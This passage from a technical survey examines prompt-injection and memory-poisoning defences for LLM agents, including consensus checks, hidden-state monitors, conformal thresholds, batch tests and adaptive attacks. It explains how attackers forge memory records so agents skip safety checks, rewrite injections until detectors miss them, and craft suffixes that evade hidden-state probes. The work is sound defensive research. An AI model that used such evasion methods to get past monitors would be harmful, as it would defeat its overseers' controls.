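### The model's own knowledge

TrustRAG's second stage compares the remaining passages with what the model learned in training, which editing the document store cannot change. The model writes what it knows about the question before seeing any documents. It then reads this text alongside the passages, groups the claims that agree, and discards those that conflict or look malicious. Finally, it decides whether to answer from its own knowledge or from the documents.

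Zhou and colleagues tested both stages, as well as RobustRAG's keyword version, with one PoisonedRAG text planted for each question. The table gives their results for Mistral-Nemo-12B on three collections of questions.

| Defence | Attack success: HotpotQA | Attack success: Natural Questions | Attack success: MS-MARCO | Clean accuracy: HotpotQA | Clean accuracy: Natural Questions | Clean accuracy: MS-MARCO |
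|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 51% | 43% | 78% | 69% | 82% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 9% | 9% | 54% | 57% | 72% |
| TrustRAG, similarity only | 54% | 40% | 44% | 74% | 66% | 79% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 13% | 11% | 12% | 78% | 69% | 82% |
| No documents at all | – | – | – | 57% | 70% | 70% |

The similarity stage barely helps against a single planted text, so most of TrustRAG's protection here comes from the model's own knowledge. RobustRAG blocks most attacks but loses a lot of accuracy on clean documents, especially on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, which the model cannot combine when it reads each passage separately. RobustRAG also does worse with Llama-3.1-8B, where half of the attacks on HotpotQA succeed.

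These questions suit a check against the model's own knowledge. On Natural Questions, the model answered 70% correctly without any documents, and retrieval did not improve on that. TrustRAG still uses the documents, since on HotpotQA it answered 78% of clean questions correctly, compared with 57% for the model alone.

But people use retrieval mainly for facts the model doesn't know. Without documents, Mistral-7B correctly answered only 8% of the recent news questions in Xiang and colleagues' experiments, and Llama-2-7B answered 2%. A model that has never seen the supplier's account number cannot tell a false one from the real one. Outdated knowledge may be worse than none, because it can support a false document. If a company replaced its chief executive last week, what the model learned in training contradicts the true report and agrees with a planted one that names the old chief executive.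 Newer models know more, but no model's training data includes last week's changes or a company's private records.

### Comparing reasoning across memories

A memory can be harmless in most situations and harmful in one. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, give the example of a note to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems sensible until a phishing email arrives. They cite a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories. A-MemGuard therefore looks at what each memory would lead the agent to do in the current task:

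1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request, four by default.
2. For each memory, the model writes out how it would handle the request and reduces this to a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path.
3. Another model reads all the paths, writes a consensus plan, and judges whether each path agrees with it.
4. The software drops the memories whose paths disagree and saves those paths separately as "lessons".
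5. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with similar lessons and revises the plan if it finds any.

The method assumes that most of the memory has not been poisoned. Wei and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, replacing the judge with a limit on each path's distance from the average embedding. AgentPoison still succeeded between 72% and 100% of the time, depending on the limit.

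The paper's headline claim of a cut of over 95% in attack success holds for EHRAgent, a medical-records agent, if an attack counts as successful whenever the agent retrieves a poisoned record. By this measure, AgentPoison's success rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Measured by the result of the whole task, it fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retriever. The drop was smaller on a question-answering agent, from 28–54% to 18–43%. For MINJA-style attacks, the average success rate fell from 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% on Llama-3.1-8B.

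The number of retrieved memories makes a large difference. In one EHRAgent setting, the attack succeeded 42% of the time when the agent retrieved two memories, 36% with four and 4% with eight. With only two memories, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. With only one, there is nothing to compare, and *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard for its own benchmark, had to skip the check. Rare tasks, which have few related memories, are therefore hard for memory checks as well as for votes between documents.

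A legitimate record of an unusual case can also differ from the consensus. This may help explain why, with no attack, A-MemGuard lowered EHRAgent's accuracy from 83% to 71% in one configuration and from 49% to 39% in another, though accuracy hardly changed in the other two. On the question-answering agent, accuracy rose in three of four configurations. A false alarm could also have a lasting effect, because A-MemGuard stores the rejected path as a lesson, which may lead the agent to avoid the right action next time. Token use on EHRAgent roughly doubled, from about 3,600 to 7,800.

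### Forging the consensus

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) describes an attack on A-MemGuard that makes false records the majority. The attacker, who can write to the agent's memory, plants records of safety checks that never took place, then adds records that cite the earlier ones as established practice. An agent that retrieves them may conclude it has already validated some data and skip the check.

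On EHRAgent, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials for each of three models, with or without A-MemGuard. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate only from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent, and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. The test may have been harsher than real use. The runs without an attack began with an empty memory, so there may have been few genuine records alongside the forged ones. But the forged records only need to be a majority of the few that the agent retrieves for one task, not of the whole memory.

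Karamchandani and colleagues also built a defence, SENTINEL, that examines records before the agent saves them. Among other things, it looks for phrases typical of forged records and compares any claimed number of past runs with the number of matching records in the store. It cut the attack's success rate to 0% on two agents and 6% on the third, and flagged none of 326 legitimate records. However, its phrase list came from the attack's templates, and when an attacker who knew the patterns paraphrased the records, the main check gave no significant protection.

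Another approach is to examine the records' metadata. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks leave traces there that content checks miss. For example, someone who controls a few accounts might add many related records in a short time. Checking metadata should help against reworded records, but only if the attacker cannot forge the metadata too. In Karamchandani and colleagues' work, the attacker labelled the false records as the agent's own verified reasoning, and simple source checks accepted them.

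### Commands that arrive through memory

Poisoned memory can also contain ordinary injected commands. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether models process such commands in the same way as commands in tool results. They changed the hidden state $h$ while the model ran and measured whether it still obeyed the attacker. The edit was

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda \,\max(0,\; h \cdot d - \mu_{\text{clean}})\, d$$

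where $d$ is a direction of length 1, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average of $h \cdot d$ on harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. For tool results, $d$ came from the difference between hidden states for text that served as an instruction and text that served as data. For memory, it came from the difference between trusted system memory and untrusted retrieved memory.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the edit learned from tool results cut the success rate of tool-result attacks from 85.2% to 15.4% but barely affected attacks through memory. An edit learned from memory cut the success rate of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5% and had little effect on tool-result attacks. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, the memory edit similarly cut attack success from 58.7% to 19.8%.

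Qwen also seems to represent the source of a memory in later layers than the source of a tool result. Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on its hidden states and tested them on a prompt template not used in training. For tool results, accuracy reached 100% by layer 4 of 28. For memory, it was 59% at that layer and peaked at 95% at layer 24. A monitor that reads only an early layer could therefore work on tool results but miss poisoned memories. The comparison isn't exact, because distinguishing trusted from untrusted memory may be harder.

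A detector might still transfer between sources better than these edits did. When Yu and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state that identified the source, a classifier's AUROC for distinguishing instructions from data fell only slightly, from 0.972 to 0.958. So the model appears to represent that distinction similarly across sources, even though changing its behaviour requires a different edit for each. The models were small, and most of the attacks were not adaptive. A fixed edit gave no benefit against adaptive attacks on Llama, which succeeded 26.3% of the time before the edit and 27.4% after.

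The experiments covered only injected commands. A monitor that detects when a model treats data as an instruction would probably not catch a saved note with a false account number, because the model correctly treats the note as data.

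## Setting alarm thresholds from clean traffic

A defender who has only clean traffic can set the alarm threshold to give a chosen false positive rate, but won't know how many attacks the detector catches until someone tests it on some. With labelled attacks, the defender could try several thresholds and keep the one that best balances false alarms against misses.

### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that give guarantees without assuming anything about the shape of the data. To set a threshold, the defender scores $n$ clean examples, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks a target false positive rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the score in position

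$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags any new input that scores higher. With 200 clean examples and a target of 10%, $201 \times 0.9 = 180.9$, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If a new email is clean and comes from the same source as the 200, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 positions in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top 20, which has probability 20/201, just under 10%. This holds even if the score can't tell attacks from clean emails, but such a score would also catch only about 10% of attacks.

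Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, write the same rule as a p-value. For a new input with score $s$ and clean scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and the detector flags the input if $p \le \alpha$. This p-value can never be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, a limit that *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) discusses. A false positive rate of 0.1% therefore takes at least 999 clean examples, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest clean score.

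The guarantee is an average over all the clean samples the defender might have drawn, but the actual false-alarm rate varies from sample to sample. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends a sample of about 1,000 examples for most purposes. With 200 examples and a 10% target, the actual rate will usually be between 6% and 14%. Very low targets need more data. With 999 examples and a 0.1% target, the actual rate has about a one in seven chance of being more than double the target. With 9,999 examples, the rate will usually be between 0.05% and 0.17%.

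The clean examples used to set the threshold also have to be separate from those used to build the detector, because the detector's scores for the examples it was built on will be too normal. Incomplete separation may have contributed to the overshoot that Min and colleagues saw with Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting.

### When new traffic differs from the reference set

The rank argument fails if new clean inputs don't resemble the reference set. When a company connects its email assistant to a calendar, a detector whose reference set contains only emails may score every calendar entry as unusual. The same can happen when a new customer writes in another language. Longer contexts can also shift a score, as they do with Attention Tracker's focus score.

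Kale and Vishwanath tested thresholds meant to flag 1% of normal tool results. Their probes were trained on attacks, but setting these thresholds required only clean traffic. When they set a threshold using half of an application's tasks and tested it on the other half, it usually flagged between 1% and 3% of normal results, but in one case it flagged 16%. Thresholds carried over from other applications flagged between 1% and 11%. One likely reason for the overshoot within an application is that tool results from the same task resemble each other, so a large sample from a few dozen tasks is less varied than it looks.

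Thresholds sometimes transfer well to new traffic. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) aimed for a false positive rate below 5% for each detector, then ran the detectors with the same settings on 1,000 workplace emails from the energy company Enron. A trained text classifier flagged none of the emails, a language-model judge flagged 5.0%, and two versions of a hidden-state monitor flagged 4.0% and 5.7%.

Benchmark results often don't show whether a threshold picked on one set of traffic works on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) picked each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless inputs used to test it. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a company would have to pick the threshold in advance.

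A defender can set a separate threshold for each tool, but each threshold needs its own clean sample. At a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, an assistant with 20 tools would need at least 999 clean examples per tool, or 19,980 in total. The defender can also recalibrate on recent traffic, but nobody has checked that traffic for attacks.

Attacks in the "clean" sample usually make the detector less sensitive. Suppose that 1,000 supposedly clean emails include five injections, all with higher scores than any clean email. For a 1% target, the threshold is the 991st smallest score, which is now the fifth highest among the clean emails. The false positive rate falls to 0.5%, and the detector misses attacks that a lower threshold would have caught. With ten such injections, the threshold is the lowest injection score, and the detector misses every attack that scores no higher than that.

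Bashari and colleagues prove that contamination lowers the false positive rate as long as attacks tend to score higher than clean inputs, and they observed this on nine datasets. An attacker who could fill the sample with unusually low-scoring text would cause more false alarms. Deleting the highest scores from the sample without checking them is risky because some belong to legitimate emails, and removing those pushes the false positive rate above its target. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check the highest-scoring examples, perhaps 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. This requires a few labels but no prior collection of attacks.

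### One injection in 10,000

Suppose a company's agents read a million tool results a day, of which 100 contain injections. A detector that catches 95% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate finds 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 results, or 9,999. Only one alarm in 106 is real, and if people spent a minute on each alarm, the review would take 168 hours a day. *PromptShield* (2025) uses this base-rate problem to argue that an injection detector needs a very low false positive rate.

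The table shows what lower rates would do if the detector still caught 95% of attacks.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Clean examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 9,999 |

In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. If a score ranks many harmless texts above real attacks, no threshold can separate the two. Shire and Kim (2026) tried every threshold for three kinds of trained detector in *PIDS-Bench*. None of the detectors reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of a set of harmless prompts about security-related topics.

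The result also depends on how common attacks are, which a defender rarely knows. Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of tool results contain an attack. They describe this rate as close to estimates for résumés and higher than those for web pages. At that rate, the detector with 1% false positives would raise 9,500 real alarms and 9,900 false ones.

### A second check

A slower, more accurate check can remove most of the false alarms before they reach a person. Suppose a prompted judge catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of clean results, and it examines only the 10,094 results that the first detector flagged. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, it flags about 86 of the 95 real attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are real.

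At one second per check, the estimate Kale and Vishwanath use, the judge would run for under three hours a day, compared with 278 hours to check all million results. The first detector examines everything, so it must use little compute. Monitors on hidden states fit this role well. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, for example, slowed the model by less than 0.1%. Kale and Vishwanath also cite production systems for detecting other kinds of misuse, in which putting a hidden-state probe in front of a larger classifier cut costs more than tenfold.

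The figure of 100 false alarms depends on the two checks making unrelated errors. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{both flag} \mid \text{clean}) = \Pr(\text{first flags} \mid \text{clean}) \times \Pr(\text{second flags} \mid \text{clean, first flagged})$$

Suppose the judge flags 1% of clean results overall, but 30% of those that the first detector flagged. About 3,000 false alarms then remain. This overlap in errors affects the number of false alarms much more than the number of attacks caught. Depending on how much the errors overlap, the two checks together catch between 85 and 90 of the 100 attacks and raise anywhere from 0 to 9,999 false alarms.

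Checks that respond to similar wording are likely to share false alarms. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that three widely available trained detectors flagged 13%, 19% and 46% of a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. A judge that reacts to the same words would not remove many of these alarms. A counterfactual re-run is probably a better second check after a text screen, because the re-run's false alarms come mostly from tasks that the user delegated to a document, not from wording.

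The defender can measure the overlap in false alarms without attack examples by running the second check on clean results that the first check flagged. The defender can then use the conformal rule to set the second threshold from those results alone. This takes a lot of traffic, since a first check with a 1% false positive rate flags only about 1,000 of every 100,000 clean results.

Requiring both checks to flag an input reduces false alarms, while acting on a flag from either one increases them. The LLMail-Inject organisers also stacked their detectors so that an email had to pass all of them. The detectors' separate false positive rates on the Enron emails put the stack's rate between 5.7%, if the false alarms overlap completely, and 14.7%, if they don't overlap at all. The organisers considered the stack's rate too high for real use without further calibration.

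Kale and Vishwanath's costs are projections from a benchmark, but *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports counts from real use in a related field. Its detector of malicious software packages ran at a company for 37 days, using a threshold that had flagged 10% of harmless packages in testing. It raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day, which took an engineer a few minutes a day to review. There were no attacks in that period, so the reported accuracy of 97.12% implies a false positive rate of 2.9%, well below the 10% in testing. That rate was manageable because the company checked only about 43 packages a day. On the public package index PyPI, a threshold with a 0.1% false positive rate gave 2.18 false alarms and 2.48 real detections a day.

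### Comparing whole batches

A two-sample test checks whether a batch of inputs, such as one day's tool results, comes from the same distribution as an attack-free reference set. It can detect a batch that contains too many results of one kind, even if each result looks normal on its own.

A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that is larger the closer two vectors are. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the new batch and $y$ and $y'$ from the reference,

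$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

This difference is zero if the two distributions are the same, because vectors are then as similar across the two groups as within them. Even then, samples differ slightly by chance. A permutation test, which *USAD* (2026) uses to detect attacks on image classifiers, estimates how large these chance differences get. The software pools the two groups, splits them at random many times, and sets the threshold from the differences between the random groups.

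*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at ICML 2026, applies a two-sample test to a model's hidden states and needs only an attack-free reference. The test returns an anomaly score and the hidden-state features that account for the difference from the reference, which an operator can use to start looking for the suspicious inputs. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features also split the jailbreaks into plain requests and requests wrapped in a larger framing, and the same split appeared in harmless prompts. Results may differ for injected emails, since a jailbreak usually makes up the whole prompt and an injection only a small part.

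The main difficulty is that most of a batch is harmless, which dilutes the signal from an attack. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured how this dilution affects the detection of attackers who send many queries to a model to copy it. They used MMD to compare sentence embeddings, not hidden states, in batches of 1,500 queries, and set the threshold from comparisons between clean batches. On average over 14 pairs of attack and normal traffic, MMD flagged 59% of batches when 5% of the queries were attacks, 94% when 10% were, and all of them when 25% or more were. It flagged 0.3% of clean batches.

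In a test on five of the pairs, with attacks making up 5% of queries, detection fell from 74% with batches of 1,500 queries to 1% with batches of 100.

A short calculation shows why rare attacks are so hard to detect this way. If a fraction $\rho$ of the batch consists of attacks, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{mixed}} = \rho^2 \, \mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{attacks only}}$$

The signal shrinks with the square of the injection rate, so at 5% it is 1/400 of its full strength. Random variation in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the batch size, so detecting an attack that is ten times rarer takes a batch about 100 times larger. One injection in 10,000 is 500 times rarer than 5%, so the same detection rate would take a batch about 250,000 times larger, or 375 million tool results instead of 1,500. At a million results a day, that is about a year's traffic. A test that concentrates on the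 right features could do much better. So could a separate test for each sender or customer, if the attacks are concentrated in a few of them.

Contamination of the reference set affects these tests differently from thresholds on single inputs. Liu, Guo and Dong put attack queries into the reference set and recalibrated, with these results from one run:

| Attacks in the reference set | Clean batches flagged | Batches with 5% attacks flagged | Batches with 10% attacks flagged |
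|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When the reference set is heavily contaminated, the test mostly flags clean batches, because they differ from the reference. It misses batches with the same share of attacks as the reference set, because those match it. A slow attack already under way when the company collected its reference data could therefore go unnoticed while clean days raise alarms.

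Batch tests can find campaigns that single-input checks miss, such as thousands of ordinary-looking supplier notices that all give the same new bank. They may also reveal an attacker who sends many variants of a text to find one that works. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends more work on batch-level defences for this reason. It also notes that current ones probably detect attacks only after they happen, and that attackers spread their queries over several accounts.

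A batch test usually comes too late to block a single action. At a million results a day, a batch of 1,500 takes about two minutes to arrive, but an office whose assistant reads 500 results a day would wait three days. By then the assistant has already sent the bank statements. The alarm also applies to the whole batch, so someone still has to find the injected email.

A running score over a few recent inputs can raise an alarm sooner. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) average $-\log p$ over the last ten prompts, where $p$ is a conformal p-value, and raise an alarm when the average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. On clean traffic, the average should be about 1. Ten prompts with p-values of 0.05 would not trigger a 1% threshold individually, but their average $-\log p$ is 3.0. Ten independent clean prompts would reach that average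 less than once in 100,000 times.

Qian and colleagues calibrated this method on known kinds of jailbreak to detect new ones, so it is not label-free. A defender could apply the same calculation with clean traffic as the only known source, but Qian and colleagues did not test that. They also warn that the conformal guarantee covers one observation at a time, not a whole stream. After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt to a stricter review. Because the rule requires three in a row, the first two attack prompts normally get through, and an attack by email may need only one.

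## Attackers who adapt to the detector

A company can set its detector's false positive rate in advance because ordinary senders don't rewrite their emails to avoid detection. Attackers do rewrite theirs, so the share of known attacks that a detector catches is a poor guide to how it will do against an adaptive attacker, who uses knowledge of the defence or its verdicts to revise the attack.

### What an attacker may know

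Adaptive attackers can have very different amounts of information:

- Some see only outcomes. Whoever asked for the bank statements knows that the attack worked if they arrive.
- Some know the detector's design from a paper or public code.
- Some see the detector's score or verdict for each attempt, so they can keep the changes that lower the score.
- Some have the weights of the detector and the assistant's model. They can calculate which changes to the text should lower the score, and make as many attempts as they like on their own machines.

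Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a defence's design, since it is hard to keep secret for long. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows every technical detail except secret credentials but can only watch how the deployed agent behaves.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) considers an attacker who knows how a monitor works but cannot query it. The attacker builds a stand-in for the monitor, looks for text that evades it, and sends that text to the real system. If the monitor is public and always gives the same text the same score, the stand-in is an exact copy, so any text that evades it also evades the original. The paper's own monitor uses a secret key, which the stand-in would lack.

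### Why retries matter

If each attempt evades the detector with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attacker who evades the detector 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance ($1 - 0.99^{500}$) of succeeding at least once in 500 tries.

| Chance per attempt | 10 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
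| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than it predicts. But if a detector misses 2% of attempts in half of all situations and none in the other half, its average miss rate is still 1%, and an attacker who makes 500 attempts in a single situation has only about a 50% chance of getting through at least once.

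Some deployment choices limit how many times an attacker can try. A mail system can restrict how many messages from a new sender reach the assistant, and quarantine the sender after an alarm. Munirathinam's detection software keeps a running record for each source. In one test, ten suspicious inputs just below the threshold caused the software to block a later, weaker one from the same source. An attacker with many addresses can get around both measures.

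Defenders can also limit the feedback an attacker gets. The sender of an email doesn't see the assistant's summary, so they learn that an attack worked only if something reaches them, such as a message or a request to their server. Blocking those routes cuts off the feedback and also keeps stolen data from reaching the attacker. It also helps not to explain rejections or reveal which of several detectors flagged the input, because an attacker who knows which one did can work on evading one detector at a time.

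None of this restricts an attacker who can run an exact copy of the detector on their own hardware. Keeping the threshold secret doesn't help much either, because the attacker can search for the input with the lowest score. A defender who uses a public method can still keep parts of it private, such as the clean reference set or the choice of attention heads.

### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten were meant to stop injections and two to stop jailbreaks. Three change the prompt, three retrain the model, and four are trained text filters. The other two, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on something hidden from the attacker.

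The attacks came from four families. Each repeats a loop of proposing a text, scoring the result and using the best attempts to propose the next one. Gradient methods use the model's weights to calculate promising changes to the text. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores of its attempts. Search methods have a language model rewrite earlier attempts. The fourth family was attacks written by people, over 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

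Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because they chose an attack to suit each one and used different benchmarks.

The tests of the four text filters are easier to compare because they all used the search attack on a sample of 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 tries per case. The attacker received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try. The median number of tries in the table covers only the cases where the attack succeeded.

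| Filter | Fixed template, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |

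PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on Gemini, but search got past it in 71% of cases, usually within about 50 tries. PIGuard did better than the other filters, but with it Gemini failed nearly half the tasks it would otherwise have completed. A fixed template can also make an undefended model look safe. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini without a filter, but search succeeded in 75% of cases.

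Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with automated search on 29 scenarios both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. However, the human result combines the attempts of up to several hundred people, while the search result comes from a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

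The contestants didn't know which defences, if any, were running, so they succeeded mostly by trying repeatedly. On one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%.

### Later tests

He, Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in June 2026 on two small open models. For each defence, they took the highest success rate among fixed attacks and the highest among adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the mean across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the mean was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

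These increases are smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, and they may still overstate the effect of adapting the attacks. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, which the experimenters had picked because they were vulnerable, so some of the rise may come from easier cases. The paper also proposes a competing defence, a model trained to reason about whether its actions follow from the user's task. In the paper's own tests, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against this model at most 10% of the time.

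*LLMail-Inject* reports on a Microsoft contest in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to attack a simulated email assistant. To succeed, an email had to end up in the model's context, avoid the detector, and make the assistant send a message with the right recipient and content. Contestants knew how the defences worked, could see which of these steps had succeeded, and were not penalised for failed attempts. They did not see the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the name of the tool.

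Fewer than 1% of submissions in the main phase achieved every objective, but many teams eventually succeeded, as the table shows. The success rates are for a single task, stealing a figure from another email, on GPT-4o-mini. The average numbers of failed attempts cover all tasks and both models.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier | 60% | 89 |
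| Marking outside text as data | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker, a trained probe on hidden states | 44% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | – |

The number of attempts teams needed to get through varied widely. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. For the text classifier, the standard deviation was 426, almost five times the average, so some teams got through almost at once while others needed hundreds or thousands of attempts.

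Attackers can also practise on one system and then attack another, so a strict limit on tries protects less than the retry formula suggests. Unchanged emails from the contest succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5, neither of which was part of the contest. They also succeeded 37% of the time on a simple coding agent that used GPT-4o, where only the surrounding software was different.

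Tests of more recent models have started from real injections. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live websites and built BrowseSafe-Adapt, which uses feedback from the agent's run to rewrite an injection each time it fails. They gave it up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The third column below shows the result of applying the retry formula to the success rate of the original injections.

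| Agent | Original injection | 64 independent tries would give | After up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 85% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 85% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 32% | 95% |

On GPT-5.5, Haiku and Kimi K2, rewriting worked far better than independent tries would have, so the feedback probably helped. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks much better than the formula predicts, most likely because on some tasks it resists injections however often the attacker tries. Attacks that changed something, such as a file or a message, succeeded 8% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 29% on GPT-5.5, less often than attacks that only altered the answer.

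These figures measure how well agents resist injections, not how well detectors catch them. In a separate test of 15 models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones that the same model flagged when asked to look for injections, so an attacker doesn't always have to hide an injection from a model to get the model to follow it.

### Influence and wording

An attacker can reword a request in many ways, so detectors that rely on wording are hard to keep effective. But every successful injection has to influence what the model does. A detector that measures this influence might be harder to evade, because removing the influence would also make the attack fail.

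This argument holds for influence itself, but detectors measure proxies for it, such as attention in a few heads, the hidden state at one layer, or the result of a second run. An attack can succeed without changing the proxy if its influence takes another route through the model. How well the argument holds depends on how many such routes there are and whether the attacker can find them.

In Gupta and Tembey's comparison, Attention Tracker separated successful injections from clean inputs much better than it separated failed injections from clean inputs, as one would expect of a signal that measures an injection's influence on the model. However, the attackers in that comparison never saw the detector's scores, and Gupta and Tembey call for tests with attackers who do.

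The LLMail-Inject contest suggests that evading detection makes an attack email less likely to steer the model. About 19% of the emails that a defence detected made the assistant call the send tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. This comparison pools every kind of detector, though, so it doesn't show that signals of influence are harder to fake than signals of wording.

In the second phase of the contest, contestants could no longer reuse attacks from the first, and the newer text classifier caught 49% of tool-calling emails, down from 68%. TaskTracker compares the model's hidden states before and after it reads the outside text. Running on Phi-4, it caught 88% of the first phase's tool-calling emails and 99.8% of the second's. That is encouraging, but most of the emails were not written to beat that probe.

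An attack aimed directly at a probe gave the opposite result. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) used the weights of Qwen3-4B to search for a suffix that lowered the score of a probe trained on hidden states while the model still obeyed the injection. At a false positive rate of 5%, the suffix reduced the share of attacks the probe caught from 100% to 47.5%. A text classifier caught 62.5% of the attacks without the suffix and 60% with it, so the probe lost its advantage. The comparison favours the classifier, however, because the attacker didn't try to evade it.

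The probe read a single layer, which made it easy to attack. *AttnTrace* (2025), which uses attention to trace an answer to the passages that caused it, notes that a method that reads one layer may be easier to evade, because the attacker only has to make the attention at that layer look normal. Attention Tracker reads only about three heads in Llama-3-8B.

Signals spread over more of the model may be harder to fake. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that on Qwen3-8B their probe for injections needed only about 10 attention heads per task, while their probe for obedience typically used 100 to 300, mostly different ones. Hiding obedience might therefore require changing many more heads. They report that their detector still performed well against attackers who could see its scores, but they ran that test themselves. The detector also relies on labelled attacks.

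The known-answer test and MELON also measure influence, and attackers have beaten both by writing text that takes effect in the real run but not in the test run. AttriGuard keeps the user's request in both runs, and adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time in its designers' test. The influence argument looks strongest for detectors of this kind, which check the action itself under nearly real conditions.

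Outside teams have run adaptive attacks on perplexity filters, PromptArmor, DataSentinel, MELON and A-MemGuard. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also tested Attention Tracker with an adaptive attack, which had to both lower the detector's score and hijack the model.

No outside team appears to have tested adaptive attacks against Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, the detectors built on sparse features, RAP-ID, CausalArmor, AttriGuard or batch tests on hidden states. The original paper on Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting reports an adaptive test, but only with backdoors. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge that attackers can optimise text to make hidden states look harmless, but their study of probes excludes such attacks.

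### Combining detectors

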